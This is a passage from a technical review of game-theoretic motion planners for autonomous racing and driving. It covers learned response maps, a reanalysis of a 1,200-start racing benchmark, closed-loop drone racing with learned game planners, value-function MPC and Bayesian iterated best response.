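The response map also changes how the planner settles a conflict over space. In the road-sharing game, the ego player wants all of a one-unit road and the other player wants half. Under the equal-multiplier convention, the ego player got 3/4 and the other player got 1/4. The reduced system cannot use that convention because it has no multiplier for the other player.

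The exact response is $y = \min(\tfrac12,\, 1-x)$. Every split with $x$ between 1/2 and 1 was an equilibrium of the original game and also solves the reduced system. Where the road is full, the map and the tight constraint are the same equation, $x + y = 1$, so the system does not determine $x$, and which car gives way depends on the solver's starting guess.

A small error in the learned map can determine the solution. If the map overstates the other player's share by 0.01, no ego share of 1/2 or more is feasible, and the only solution is $x = 0.49$. If it understates the share by 0.01, the constraint appears slack and the ego player takes the whole road, $x = 1$. A best response to a crowded road lies on the boundary of the safety constraint, where the sign of a small error matters most. In racing, such an error could make the solver report that no feasible plan exists when one does.

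### The learned surrogate

Rabbani and colleagues' surrogate is a small neural network for one racing scene. Two model cars share a quarter-circle bend of radius 3.5 m, and each car's centre may be up to 0.5 m to either side of the centre line. A plan covers ten steps of 0.05 s, or half a second.

The network receives the other car's current state and the ego car's planned states, 48 numbers in total. It has three hidden layers, of 128, 128 and 64 units, and outputs ten accelerations and ten steering angles. These layer sizes give it about 32,000 adjustable weights. A smooth squashing function keeps each output within the car's limits of ±2 m/s² and ±25 degrees.

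The planner then feeds the predicted controls through the known vehicle dynamics to obtain a path. This rules out motion that the vehicle model could not produce, such as a sideways jump, but the predicted manoeuvre may still not be the one a driver would choose. All the functions are smooth, so the solver can differentiate the whole calculation.

The map takes the ego car's future as an input, which may seem to give the other driver foresight. Rabbani and colleagues point out that the ego plan is an unknown in the computation, and the solver adjusts both cars' plans until they are consistent. This follows from using an open-loop equilibrium, but a real driver sees only what the ego car has done so far and may respond later than the map predicts.

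Training minimizes a loss with three terms:

$$30\sum_{k=0}^{9} w_k \|\hat u_{2,k} - u_{2,k}\|^2 + 150\sum_{k=0}^{10} w_k \|\hat x_{2,k} - x_{2,k}\|^2 + 50\sum_{k=0}^{10} \max\!\big(0,\ d_{\text{safe}}^2 - \|p_{1,k} - \hat p_{2,k}\|^2\big)^2.$$

Hats mark predictions. The first term penalizes errors in the controls, and the second penalizes errors in the resulting states. The second term is needed because a small steering error early in the plan moves the path further and further from the correct one. The weights $w_k = 0.92^k$ decrease over the plan, so a state error at the last step counts 43 per cent as much as one at the start. The third term penalizes predicted positions closer to the ego car than the safety distance of 0.25 m.

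This third term has little influence because it squares a difference between squared distances, which gives a very small number. For a predicted separation of 0.17 m, the penalty is about 0.055. Moving the prediction 0.08 m away from the recorded path would restore the safety distance but add between 0.4 and 0.9 to the state term. The network therefore learns to keep clear mostly by copying examples in which the other car did so.

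Rabbani and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data set's 27,067 trajectory samples for validation. The table gives the root-mean-square errors on the validation data.

| Quantity | Error |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | 0.155 m/s² |
| Steering | 0.073 rad (4.2°) |
| Heading | 0.055 rad (3.2°) |
| Progress along the track | 0.008 m |
| Sideways position | 0.024 m |
| Overall position | 0.025 m |

The overall position error is a tenth of the safety distance. About 90 per cent of the squared error is sideways, so the error is most dangerous when the cars are next to each other, where it changes the gap between them by almost the same amount.

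The worst case is much less reassuring. Rabbani and colleagues report a maximum violation of 0.0331 m², measured as a shortfall in squared distance. Since the required squared distance is 0.0625 m², the predicted separation was

$$\sqrt{0.0625 - 0.0331} \approx 0.17 \text{ m},$$

or 0.08 m too close. That is about three times the typical position error and nearly a third of the safety distance. The planner applies the safety distance to the predicted path as a separate constraint, so it should reject a plan with this predicted separation. But the figure indicates how far the surrogate can be from any reply that a collision-avoiding driver would give.

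A smooth network will have trouble where the other car's best reply changes abruptly. If the other car can pass the ego car on the left or the right, for example, a small sideways shift in the ego plan can switch the best reply from one side to the other. Near that switch, a network trained on squared error tends to predict an average of the two paths, which leads into the ego car. More training samples would narrow the region where this happens but could not remove the jump. If such cases are rare, they barely affect the average validation error, even though they are the ones in which the two cars compete for the same space.

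The network would also need new training data for a different bend or a more aggressive opponent, because its input does not include the curvature of the track or anything about the other driver's preferences.

### A residual that misses errors in the map

A learned map gives only an approximate equilibrium, so a user needs some measure of how approximate it is. Rabbani and colleagues offer the residual

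$$\|Z_2 - \hat{\mathcal{B}}_2(Z_1)\|,$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{B}}_2$ is the surrogate. This is the gap between the other car's plan in the solution and the reply that the surrogate predicts. But the reduced system already requires the two to be equal. The residual is therefore zero, up to numerical tolerance, at every converged solution, however poor the surrogate is.

In the two-car example, suppose the learned map is too high by 0.2 everywhere, so that $\hat v_2 = (v_1-1)/2 + 0.2$. The reduced system gives $v_1 = 0.467$ and $v_2 = -0.067$, with a residual of exactly zero. The other car would actually respond to $v_1 = 0.467$ with $v_2 = -0.267$, so the plan mispredicts $v_2$ by the full 0.2.

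The residual can show that a solver has stopped too early, but measuring inconsistency with the actual game requires a comparison with the true response, $\|Z_2 - \mathcal{B}_2(Z_1)\|$. In the follow-up, Rabbani and colleagues define the error as the largest gap between the learned and true maps over all ego plans. The validation errors in the table average the same kind of gap over sampled ego plans. A planner keeps plans that appear to satisfy the safety constraint rather than choosing at random, and some of them appear safe only because the surrogate has placed the other car too far away.

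In the racing simulation, the experimenter can check the prediction directly by solving the other car's problem once for each plan the solver returns and comparing the true best response with the predicted one. The iterated-best-response solver in the same tests already solves the other car's problem, but Rabbani and colleagues do not report this comparison.

*An active learning method for solving competitive multi-agent decision-making and control problems* (Fabiani and Bemporad, 2022) makes such a check part of its method. An outside observer fits a simple linear model to each player's responses and finds the point most consistent with all the models. The observer then presents that point to the real players, records how each would respond, and refits the models. In the example above, one such query would reveal the 0.2 error, and correcting the model's constant term would bring the answer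 to 1/3.

Because the queries concentrate near the candidate equilibrium, the models only need to be accurate there. Fabiani and Bemporad prove that if the queries, replies and model parameters all converge, the result is a point where every player's real response matches its current action, but they do not guarantee convergence. Still, their stopping point depends on the players' actual behaviour, unlike the residual, which depends only on the surrogate.

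This method requires players who answer hypothetical questions. In one example, electric-car owners' chargers report how much power they would draw in response to the others' demand. *Actively learning equilibria in Nash games with misleading information* (Franci, Fabiani and Bemporad, 2025) extends the method to noisy answers but assumes that the noise averages to zero and that nobody deliberately misleads the observer. A racing driver has an incentive to mislead a rival, and a motorway driver cannot answer a series of questions in the half second before a merge.

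### Access to the opponent moves offline

Rabbani and colleagues remove the other car's objective from the calculation that runs on the road. They still have to obtain the other car's responses beforehand, and every way of doing that requires some access to the other player.

The most direct way to build the response map is to solve the other car's optimization problem offline for many ego plans. This requires $J_2$ and all the private constraints, as a full-information solver does. The surrogate then stores the solutions for the planner to look up while driving. This can be useful, for instance when the other car's problem takes too long to solve online, but it does not help when the other driver's objective is unknown.

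A response map can be learned from recorded traffic without knowing the other car's objective. However, planning requires predicting how the other car would respond if the ego car changed its plan, and recordings show only which motions occurred together. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) warn in *Interventional Behavior Prediction* that a predictor trained on such data may overstate the ego car's influence on others, which makes it risky to use for planning.

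The two-car example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the recordings contain many other drivers with different goals $g$, while the recorded ego car always has the same goal and always plays the equilibrium. As in the section on inverse games, the recorded velocities are $v_1 = 1/2 + g/6$ and $v_2 = g/3$. Every recording lies on the line

$$v_2 = 2v_1 - 1.$$

A network trained on these pairs would fit them perfectly and predict that the other car changes its velocity by twice as much as the ego car does. Any one driver actually changes velocity by half as much as the ego car. The recorded line describes how the ego car responded to the other drivers, so it is the ego car's own optimality condition, rearranged. If the planner uses this line as the response map, the two equations of the reduced system become identical and every velocity is a solution.

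Demonstrations can avoid this confusion if the engineer scripts the ego car's motion, or chooses it at random, and has people drive the other car in a simulator or on a test track. The ego car's motion then cannot depend on the other driver's goal, so any systematic difference in how people drive reflects a response to that motion. The demonstrations have to cover many ego plans, including ones that a sensible driver would rarely choose, because the solver may evaluate such plans while searching for a solution. Close encounters are the most useful examples but the hardest to stage safely with real cars.

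With any of the three kinds of data, the surrogate learns the responses of the drivers who produced the data. The inverse-game planners described earlier can revise their estimate of a driver's objective when that driver turns out to be in a hurry. The surrogate's weights are fixed, and its only information about the driver is the car's position, heading and speed at the start of the plan, so it gives the same prediction for a patient driver and an aggressive one if those three values are the same.

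The planner also needs the other car's dynamics while it runs to turn the predicted controls into a path. Rabbani and colleagues use the same simple vehicle model for both cars, one that ignores tyre slip. On a wet bend, the other driver might choose exactly the steering and acceleration that the network predicts and still run wide into the space the ego car had planned to use.

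## The 1,200-start racing test: success, slow cases and collisions

Rabbani and colleagues tested their learned response map in simulation, on the same quarter-circle bend its training data came from. They drew 1,200 random pairs of starting states and ran three planners from each pair. Two of these, DG-SQP and iterated best response (IBR), use the other car's objective and constraints while they run, and the third uses the learned map instead.

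The cars start between 0.25 m (the safety distance) and 0.7 m apart, close enough to get in each other's way. Every planner uses the same starts, the same ten steps of 0.05 s, the same limits on the cars and the same policy for initial guesses. The test starts do not appear in the training data but come from the same distribution. The timings cover one solve on a single thread of a laptop processor and exclude data collection and network training.

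Rabbani and colleagues set out to show that the reduced problem recovers an equilibrium when it uses the other car's true response, and that it still gives safe, feasible plans close to an equilibrium when it uses a learned one. They say they are not trying to beat full-information solvers on speed or accuracy.

| Planner | Success | Median time | p95 time | Iterations (median / p95) | Collision violations |
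|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-SQP | 62.0% | 0.697 s | 7.337 s | 19 / 255 | 0.81% |
| IBR | 88.4% | 0.243 s | 0.838 s | 2 / 3 | 8.39% |
| Learned map | 70.0% | 0.838 s | 2.204 s | 23 / 41 | 7.14% |

Times and iterations cover successful runs only. A collision violation is a plan with a negative collision margin.

The two planners with full access to the other car's objective differ by 26 percentage points in success rate, and the learned map falls between them. So the choice of solver mattered at least as much in this test as access to that objective.

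### From percentages to counts

The collision percentages match 6 violations in 744 successful DG-SQP runs, 89 in 1,061 for IBR and 60 in 840 for the learned map. No whole number of violations out of 1,200 would round to any of the three percentages, so they must refer to successful runs only. A planner that solves few starts can therefore have a low collision rate and still produce few safe plans. The next table combines the success and collision rates. Its figures are calculated from the published ones and do not appear in the paper.

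| Planner | Solved | Solved without a violation | Share of all 1,200 starts | p95 ÷ median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-SQP | 744 | 738 | 61.5% | 10.5 |
| IBR | 1,061 | 972 | 81.0% | 3.4 |
| Learned map | 840 | 780 | 65.0% | 2.6 |

DG-SQP has by far the lowest collision rate but also produces the fewest collision-free plans. The learned map produces 42 more than DG-SQP, and IBR produces 192 more than the learned map.

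### Slow solves and missing failures

Rabbani and colleagues emphasise that the learned map has a much lighter runtime tail than DG-SQP. Among successful solves, its p95 is less than a third of DG-SQP's. Its ratio of p95 to median is also low, but this is less impressive because its median is high, at 0.838 s, the same as IBR's p95.

All these times have survivorship bias because they exclude failed runs. DG-SQP failed on 456 starts and the learned map on 360, so their published times cover only the easier starts.

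A simple correction is to count a failed start as one that never gets a plan. IBR then solves 84 per cent of all starts within 0.838 s, and the learned map solves 35 per cent. The learned map reaches 66.5 per cent at 2.204 s, and DG-SQP reaches 59 per cent at 7.337 s. No planner solved 95 per cent of the starts, so none has a finite 95th-percentile solve time over all of them.

This correction is harsh on solvers that fail quickly, because a car whose solver fails within 50 ms can start braking while a car with a slower solver would still be waiting several seconds for a result. Rabbani and colleagues do not report how long the failed runs took.

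DG-SQP's slow solves are slow because they take more iterations. Dividing time by iterations gives about 0.04 s per iteration at the median and 0.03 s at the 95th percentile. These figures are rough, because the run with the median time may not be the run with the median number of iterations. The learned map also takes about 0.04 s per iteration at the median, so evaluating the network does not make its iterations noticeably slower than DG-SQP's.

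None of the planners is fast enough to drive the cars in real time. Each plan covers only 0.5 s, and the median solve takes longer than that for both DG-SQP and the learned map. During the learned map's median solve, a car at the top speed of 2 m/s would travel 1.7 m, while the plan covers at most 1 m. IBR's median solve takes about half of the 0.5 s it is planning for.

To replan at every 0.05 s step, the learned-map planner would have to run 17 times faster at the median and 44 times faster at the 95th percentile. Rabbani and colleagues have not yet optimized their code and expect compiled code and automatic code generation to help.

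### Why IBR needs only two rounds

In the two-car example with one time step, IBR needs ten rounds to reach an accuracy of one in a million. In the racing test, the median was two rounds and the 95th percentile was three.

The racing cost function probably explains this. It penalizes the ego car's control effort, abrupt control changes and speed, as well as the other car's final progress, and it rewards the ego car's own final progress. As in the 2024 races of Zhu and Borrelli, the other car's progress term does not affect the ego car's decision, so only the collision constraint links that decision to the other car.

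If the other car's cost has the same form, IBR should take about two rounds. The cars plan around each other in one round, and the next confirms that neither would change its plan. The road-sharing game works the same way. If the ego player starts with 0.7 of the road, the other player takes the remaining 0.3. The ego player cannot then take more than 0.7, so IBR stops at an equilibrium, but the initial guess determined which player gave way.

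IBR's speed advantage may therefore not carry over to a race in which one car gains by matching the other's sideways position to block it. The blocking car's best plan there changes whenever its rival moves, even when the two are far enough apart to be safe.

### The learned map's failures

The optimizer IPOPT reported 358 of the learned map's 360 failures as infeasible, meaning it could not satisfy the ego car's constraints and the predicted response together. The other two hit the iteration limit or failed in the routine that tries to restore feasibility.

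IPOPT searches locally and returns "infeasible" when it reaches a point where no small change would reduce the constraint violation. A feasible plan may still exist elsewhere, for example on the other side of the opponent.

Some starts may have no safe plan, because the sampling checks only the initial distance between the cars. For example, a car travelling at 2 m/s might start 0.26 m directly behind a stationary one. It covers 0.1 m in the first step, so it ends up closer than the safety distance however it steers or brakes. Rabbani and colleagues also point out that a nonconvex game may not have an equilibrium.

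However, most of the learned map's failures were on starts that had a solution. IBR solved 1,061 of the same 1,200 starts and the learned map solved 840, so IBR must have solved at least 221 of the 360 on which the learned map failed. At most 139 of those 360 had no solution.

The remaining failures could come from errors in the map or from IPOPT's search of the reduced problem. A map error can remove valid solutions, as it did in the road-sharing game, but IPOPT is a local optimizer and might fail even with a perfect map.

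Testing the exact response in place of the network would separate the two causes. Rabbani and colleagues use an exact map only in the two-car example, so the racing test provides no direct evidence for the first of their two aims. IBR comes closest to such a test because it computes the other car's response by solving that car's own problem, but it also searches for the equilibrium differently.

The plan left by a failed run is also a poor fallback. Rabbani and colleagues found much larger constraint violations in the infeasible runs than in the successful ones. The learned-map planner would therefore need a separate emergency manoeuvre for about three starts in ten. By contrast, when DG-SQP failed in Zhu and Borrelli's 2022 tests, most of its unfinished plans still kept the cars apart and on the track.

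### What the collision rates measure

The learned map's collision rate is slightly lower than IBR's, but the difference is only about one standard error and could easily be chance. IBR was given the other car's true objective and constraints and still produced about as many collisions, so missing information cannot be their only cause.

Numerical rounding may be another cause. The solvers require the squared distance between the cars to be at least 0.0625 m², with a tolerance of about one millionth. A plan that uses all of this tolerance leaves the cars 2 micrometres too close. The collision count includes any negative margin, however small, and racing plans often run up to the safety limit, where a rounding error is enough to make the margin negative.

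Consistent with this explanation, Rabbani and colleagues describe the violations in successful runs as small and find that the constraint errors in those runs cluster near the numerical tolerance. They do not report how many plans fell short by a millimetre or more. If few did, most of the violations are harmless, and DG-SQP's much lower violation rate gives it little safety advantage.

The check also covers only the 11 instants at which the plan specifies positions. Outland and Arya (2026), in *A Fast Convergent Algorithm for Solving Non-convex Partially-Decoupled Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, warn that a plan can satisfy its constraints at every such instant and break them in between. Their solver prevents this by adding up the violation continuously along the path. The effect is small in the racing test because two cars travelling in the same direction can move at most 0.1 m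 relative to each other in one step. If they are exactly 0.25 m apart at both ends, they come no closer than about 0.245 m in between.

A wrong prediction could do much more harm, and the collision rate probably does not measure it. Rabbani and colleagues calculate the margins from the trajectories that each solver returns. For the learned map, the other car's returned trajectory is apparently the surrogate's prediction, so a plan counts as safe if the ego car keeps clear of the other car's predicted position.

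The surrogate's typical position error on the validation data was 2.5 cm, more than 10,000 times the 2 micrometres the tolerance allows. A plan could therefore count as collision-free even if the other car would actually be well inside the safety distance. IBR does not have this weakness in the simulation, because it plans with the other car's actual objective.

The similar collision rates are therefore not evidence that the learned map is as safe as full access. Testing that would require letting the other car choose its own motion and measuring the distance to its actual path.

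### Why DG-SQP solved so few starts

DG-SQP has a better reputation than this test suggests. Schweppe and Schmuck describe it as more robust than PATH and ALGAMES, particularly in racing, but too slow for real-time use. Of the 2022 tests, the closest to this one is the 90-degree bend with ten-step plans, where Zhu and Borrelli solved all 200 starts in an average of 0.03 s. Those plans covered one second, twice as long as in the 1,200-start test.

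By the same counting as before, IBR solved at least 317 of the 456 starts on which DG-SQP failed, so most of those starts were solvable. Rabbani and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of solving for both cars at once under tight collision constraints. That is plausible, since Outland and Arya also report that sequential quadratic programming has had numerical trouble with strongly nonconvex games. But the earlier tests had collision constraints too, so something else must have changed.

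One difference is the tolerance, which Rabbani and colleagues set at $10^{-6}$ for every solver, while Zhu and Borrelli used $10^{-3}$ in 2022 and $10^{-4}$ in 2024. Many of the DG-SQP runs that failed in 2022 oscillated around a solution. A run that oscillates with an error of $10^{-4}$ would pass the 2022 test but fail the new one.

A stricter tolerance also takes more iterations, because DG-SQP reduces its error by a roughly constant factor with each one. The new test took a median of 19 iterations, compared with an average of 4 on the 2022 bend. Each iteration also took about five times as long, which may reflect the computer or the implementation. The failures are unlikely to be due to too few iterations. The 2022 tests stopped every run at 50 iterations, while one in twenty successful runs in the new test took about 255 or more.

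The close starts may also have made the problem harder, but they cannot be the whole explanation. On the 2022 racetrack, the cars started within 1.2 car lengths of each other (roughly half a metre for a tenth-scale car), and DG-SQP still solved 81 per cent of those starts with 15-step plans. However, Zhu and Borrelli kept the two cars' speeds within 25 per cent of each other. Rabbani and colleagues mention no such limit, and a fast car close behind a slow one has much less room to manoeuvre.

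The choice of coordinates is another possible cause, but it seems unlikely. Rabbani and colleagues use the exact track coordinates that caused DG-SQP much trouble on the L-shaped track. On the quarter-circle, the centre of the bend is 3.5 m from the centre line and the cars may stray only 0.5 m from that line, so the denominator in the progress equation stays between 0.86 and 1.14 for every permitted position. A car also could not reach the centre of the bend in half a second.

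Track coordinates also complicate the collision constraint, as Zhu and Borrelli note, because the solver has to convert both cars' positions before comparing them. This drawback could matter more here than the first. The 2022 version avoided the conversion by carrying ordinary $x$ and $y$ positions alongside the track coordinates.

Rerunning DG-SQP on the same 1,200 starts with a tolerance of $10^{-3}$ would be an easy way to measure how much of the drop comes from the tolerance. Until someone does this, the 62 per cent is a result for one implementation and one set of stopping rules, so it is weak evidence that a learned map is more reliable than joint solving in general.

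### The cost to the ego car

A planner could avoid collisions by giving way every time, so Rabbani and colleagues also compare the ego car's cost. For each start that both planners solved, they subtract the full-information planner's cost from the learned map's. The differences centre near zero, and the median is slightly negative against both DG-SQP and IBR, meaning a lower cost with the learned map. In a few cases the learned map's cost is clearly higher, which they attribute to the planners finding different local equilibria, such as passing on different sides.

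Pairing costs by start is sensible, because costs from different starts are not comparable, but it excludes every start on which either planner failed. Based on the success counts, the comparison with DG-SQP includes between 384 and 744 pairs, and the one with IBR between 701 and 840. Harder starts are probably underrepresented in both comparisons.

The slightly lower median also does not prove better driving, because the ego cost includes the other car's final progress, which for the learned map comes from the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate places the other car too far back, the calculated ego cost falls without any change on the track. The comparison supports Rabbani and colleagues' more modest conclusion that the ego costs are comparable when both planners succeed.

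### Proposed remedies

Rabbani and colleagues acknowledge the test's main limits. It uses single open-loop plans on one fixed track and a vehicle model that ignores tyre slip. They plan to test the method in closed loop, with model errors and extra safety measures, and to make the learned response more accurate and easier to optimize.

They suggest enlarging the safety distance to reduce violations. A one-millimetre buffer would cover rounding errors, but covering the surrogate's typical error would take about 2.5 cm, and the worst shortfall in validation would take 8 cm. Buffers of that size would make the infeasibility problem worse. For example, two cars that start 0.26 m apart would break a 0.275 m limit before either had moved.

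They also suggest adding a detector for situations unlike the training data. It would be useful on a different bend or against an unfamiliar driver, but it would probably have done little in this test, because the planner failed on 30 per cent of the 1,200 starts even though they came from the same distribution as the training data.

Their proposal to train on more close interactions addresses those failures more directly if errors in the map caused them, but it would not help much if the cause was IPOPT's local search. Starting the search from several initial guesses, as Le Cleac'h and colleagues recommended for ALGAMES, would be easier to try first.

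## Learned game components in closed-loop racing and driving

In the 1,200-start racing test, each planner computed one plan and never had to follow it, so a slow solve did no harm. *Strategizing at Speed* (Papuc, Peters and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of slow solves in drone racing by running the same simulated races twice, once with the clock paused during every solve and once with the clock running, so that the drones kept flying while their planners computed.

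### A drone race with one-sided responsibility

Two drones race for up to five laps, and the one that spends more time in front wins. The drone behind, called the attacker, may fly 1 m/s faster than the defender in front. The attacker alone must keep the drones at least 0.35 m apart. A drone loses if it comes closer than this as the attacker, exceeds its speed limit, misses a gate or strays more than 2 m from the track.

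Two of the planners compute everything during the race and use the same cost function, which rewards progress and penalizes control effort and distance from the centre line. One is a contouring MPC, which balances accuracy in following a path against speed along it and assumes the opponent will keep its current velocity. The other finds a Nash equilibrium with the PATH solver, so it uses the opponent's cost function as well as its own.

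The cost function penalises collisions only for the attacker, so the defender's best plan is the same whatever the attacker does. A solver could therefore find the equilibrium by planning for the defender alone and then finding the attacker's best response. Since the defender has no reaction to model, I think the game solver's advantage in these races comes from a better forecast of the defender. On a bend, the constant-velocity forecast has the defender going straight, while the game solver predicts that it will follow the track. That prediction is correct because the opposing MPC drone has the same cost function.

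### The game solver's advantage at higher speed

With the clock paused, the game solver won every race against MPC, whether attackers could fly at 2 m/s or 3 m/s. Each speed setting had 120 races on three tracks. The game solver overtook once in every race it started from behind, and MPC never overtook.

When the race continued during each solve, the game solver still won most races at 2 m/s but lost its advantage at 3 m/s. A solve took about 60 ms on average, and a drone at 3 m/s covers 18 cm in that time, which is half the required separation. Some solves took more than two seconds. A drone that reaches the end of its old plan before a new one arrives has no valid command and drifts off the track.

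To confirm that delay was the cause, Papuc and colleagues paused the clock again and added a fixed delay to the game solver's commands. MPC then won more races, although the game solver's plans were as good as before.

Papuc (2025) explains the wins and losses in *Interaction-aware autonomous drone racing*, a master's thesis on an earlier version of the system. Each speed setting had 80 races on four tracks. In a clean win, neither drone broke a rule.

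| Attacker's top speed | Game solver's wins, clock paused | Game solver's wins, clock running | MPC's wins, clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 80 | 41 (20 clean) | 39 (6 clean) |
| 3 m/s | 79 | 34 (0 clean) | 46 (21 clean) |
| 5 m/s | 40 | 15 (8 clean) | 65 (56 clean) |

At 3 m/s, when computation time counted, the game solver won 34 races, all because the MPC drone came too close. MPC won 46, 25 of them because the game solver's drone broke a speed limit or left the track. The game solver's drone never came too close, but it lost races when late plans made it lose control. The MPC drone's collisions resulted from poor forecasts.

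In this version, a plan covers 0.75 s. The game solver took a median of 47 ms per solve and about 2 s at the slowest, compared with 17 ms and about 0.5 s for MPC. The game solver's long solves tended to occur during overtaking, when the drones are close together and the problem is hardest.

Neither drone could overtake on these tracks at 5 m/s, so whichever started in front won. The 40 wins at that speed with the clock paused therefore do not show that the game solver's forecast had become useless. When Papuc doubled the size of the tracks and halved the penalty for leaving the centre line, the game solver won 79 of 80 races. (MPC had a larger collision penalty in the 5 m/s races because it kept crashing without one.) A better forecast still helps at high speed if there is room to pass and the solver can deliver it in time.

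### Playing the game during training

Papuc and colleagues moved most of the computation into training. Their learned model predictive game uses a neural network for each drone that outputs a plan directly. The training data contain no solved games. Instead, both networks propose plans for the same state $x$, and each network's weights $W_i$ are adjusted to reduce that drone's own cost:

$$W_i \leftarrow W_i - \alpha\, \nabla_{W_i} J_i\big(\pi_{W_1}(x),\, \pi_{W_2}(x)\big).$$

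Here $\pi_{W_i}(x)$ is drone $i$'s plan and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each update holds the other drone's plan fixed, as a Nash player does. In the two-car example, each network would reduce to a single number, the car's velocity. If both velocities start at 0 and the step size is 0.2, the ego car's velocity goes to 0.4, 0.32 and then 0.336 as it approaches the equilibrium value of 1/3. A full network learns such answers for many starting states, so the planner need not repeat the search during a race.

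The network receives the opponent's relative position and velocity, the drone's own motion, three points on the track ahead, and whether the drone is attacking. Its last layer solves a small optimization problem to find the closest plan the drone can physically fly. The training states come from simulated races between the current networks. In these races, a drone keeps its old plan half the time, as if the new one were late, so the networks train on the kinds of delay that hurt the online solver. The drone's commands also contain random noise.

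The learned planner takes 3.5 ms per plan, about a fourteenth of the online game solver's time. At 3 m/s, it reliably beat both MPC and the online solver when computation time counted. It also beat the online solver when computation time did not count, so faster computation cannot be the only reason. Papuc and colleagues explain that the online solver often settles on a cautious local equilibrium and misses chances to overtake, whereas training explores more manoeuvres.

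They also raced real drones on a figure-eight track, with eight races for each pair of planners. The learned planner again did best, and delays again held back the online solver. The planners ran on a laptop, and a motion-capture system supplied the drones' positions, so perception errors had little effect.

This method is trained with full access to both drones' cost functions and dynamics, but during a race it needs only the opponent's position, velocity and role. It raced against planners that were not used in its training but shared its cost function, so the races did not test it against opponents with different aims.

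The 2025 thesis did include such a test, for an earlier learned planner that chose among several candidate plans. Papuc added a term to the online game solver's cost to reward a defender for getting close to the attacker. With the clock paused, this blocking drone consistently beat the learned planner, which had never seen such behaviour in training, by causing collisions. The ordinary game solver had no model of blocking either, but it often avoided the blocker and overtook it. This may be because it solves a new problem from the current positions at every step.

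The earlier learned planner also won races in a way that would be unacceptable on a road. All its wins against MPC came from the MPC drone getting too close, partly because the learned planner would brake suddenly, which MPC's constant-velocity forecast could not predict. The rules blame the attacker for a collision, so the defender can win by provoking one. Papuc judged this planner not safe enough to fly on real drones. The 2026 version flew on real drones, but its races did not include a blocking opponent.

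Training against a wider range of opponents might help. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) reports that drone-racing policies trained through competition generalize to some extent to opponents not seen in training.

### Learning the outcome of a game

Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, train a network on solved games to predict only how each game ends. An ordinary MPC then uses this prediction to evaluate possible endpoints for its own short plan. They call the method implicit game-theoretic MPC.

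For racing, they sampled random starting states for two cars on an L-shaped track and solved each game with DG-SQP, using plans of 25 steps of 0.1 s. For each solution, they recorded how far ahead each car finished:

$$R_1 = s_{1,25} - s_{2,25}, \qquad R_2 = -R_1,$$

where $s_{i,25}$ is car $i$'s progress along the track at the last step. About 1,800 samples were enough to train a small network $V$ that takes the two cars' states and predicts $R_1$. A network like this is called a *value function*.

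During the race, the MPC plans ten steps ahead and solves

$$\min_{Z_1}\; \sum_{k=0}^{9} \ell(x_{1,k}, u_{1,k}) \;-\; V(x_{1,10},\, \hat x_{2,10}),$$

where $\ell$ penalizes departures from the racing line and control effort, and $\hat x_{2,10}$ is the forecast state of the other car. The ego car must also stay a safe distance from the forecast path. The second term, called the terminal cost, favours end states from which the ego car would do well in the game that follows. A one-second plan can therefore take account of an interaction that lasts another 2.5 seconds.

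The method needs the other car's full objective offline, when DG-SQP solves the training games, but while driving it needs only a forecast of the other car's path. In the racing tests, that forecast was the other car's actual planned path with random noise added. No planner has that information on a real track, so the tests are weak evidence of how well the method works with an ordinary forecast.

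Kim and colleagues compared the learned terminal cost with a simple one that rewards only progress. The car that started in front was 10 per cent slower than the other. They ran each combination from 100 starts.

| Faster car's terminal cost | Slower car's terminal cost | Result for the faster car |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Won consistently, by 6.5 car lengths on average |
| Progress only | Learned | Lost every race, by 1.4 car lengths on average |
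| Learned | Progress only | Won every race, by 8.1 car lengths on average |
| Progress only | Progress only | Won about half |

The learned terminal cost thus outweighed a 10 per cent speed advantage. But part of the benefit may be unrelated to the opponent. The value function extends the planning horizon by 2.5 seconds and favours positions near the racing line, which would also help a car on an empty track. Comparing it with a value function trained on a car driving alone would show how much of the gain comes from the longer horizon and how much from the game.

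Kim and colleagues include starts that DG-SQP cannot solve in the training data and label them with a low reward, so that the MPC learns to avoid states that lead to a collision. In the 1,200-start test, however, iterated best response solved most of the starts on which DG-SQP failed. If the same is true of the training starts, the value function would steer the car away from some positions that are safe but hard for DG-SQP to solve.

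They also tested cooperation at an intersection without traffic lights. The reward was the two cars' combined progress after 20 seconds, and each of the eight route combinations had its own value function. Both cars started from rest and exchanged their planned paths without delay. With the progress-only terminal cost, the share of runs in which both MPC planners always found a feasible plan ranged from 0 to 95 per cent, depending on the routes. In one combination, every run ended in gridlock. With the learned cost, both planners always found a feasible plan in at least 97 per cent of runs for every combination, and no run ended in gridlock.

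This success depends on both cars using the same value function, which implicitly determines who goes first. In the road-sharing game, either player could give way, and equal multipliers resolved this by convention. The shared value function serves the same purpose here, but a human driver at the intersection would not know about it.

The learned cost also slowed planning, raising average solve times from 0.045–0.087 s to 0.061–0.10 s. The MPC advances in steps of 0.1 s, so on some routes the average solve took the whole step.

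In the racing tests, the progress-only car differed at least somewhat from the equilibrium players in the training games. At the intersection, both cars always used the same terminal cost. Neither study included an aggressive or inattentive opponent. Kim and colleagues leave new track layouts and more than two vehicles to future work.

### Forecasts in place of an objective

*Driving is a Game*, by Distelzweig and colleagues, does not write down the other drivers' objectives, even during training. Its planner, Bayesian Iterative Best Response (BIBeR), uses a motion predictor trained on 150,000 recorded traffic scenes. For every nearby car, the predictor takes a map and the last two seconds of motion and returns five possible paths with their probabilities. Another program generates up to 128 candidate paths for the ego car. All the paths cover four seconds.

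Unlike ordinary iterated best response, BIBeR keeps the candidate paths fixed and changes only their weights:

$$w \leftarrow w\, e^{\,c R},$$

where $R$ is the path's reward and $c$ is a confidence value between 0 and 1. The ego car's reward covers progress, comfort and distance from other cars. The other cars' reward covers distance alone, and the predictor's probabilities stand in for everything else their drivers want.

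For example, suppose the ego car wants to merge in front of a car that has an 80 per cent probability of keeping its speed and 20 per cent of braking. Merging would cause a collision if the other car kept its speed, and the penalty for a collision is 1.5. If merging is the ego car's only option and $c = 1$, one round multiplies the weight of "keep speed" by $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22. Its probability drops to 47 per cent, and a second round lowers it to 17 per cent. The forecast changes only because the planner assumes that drivers avoid collisions, not because of anything the other driver has done.

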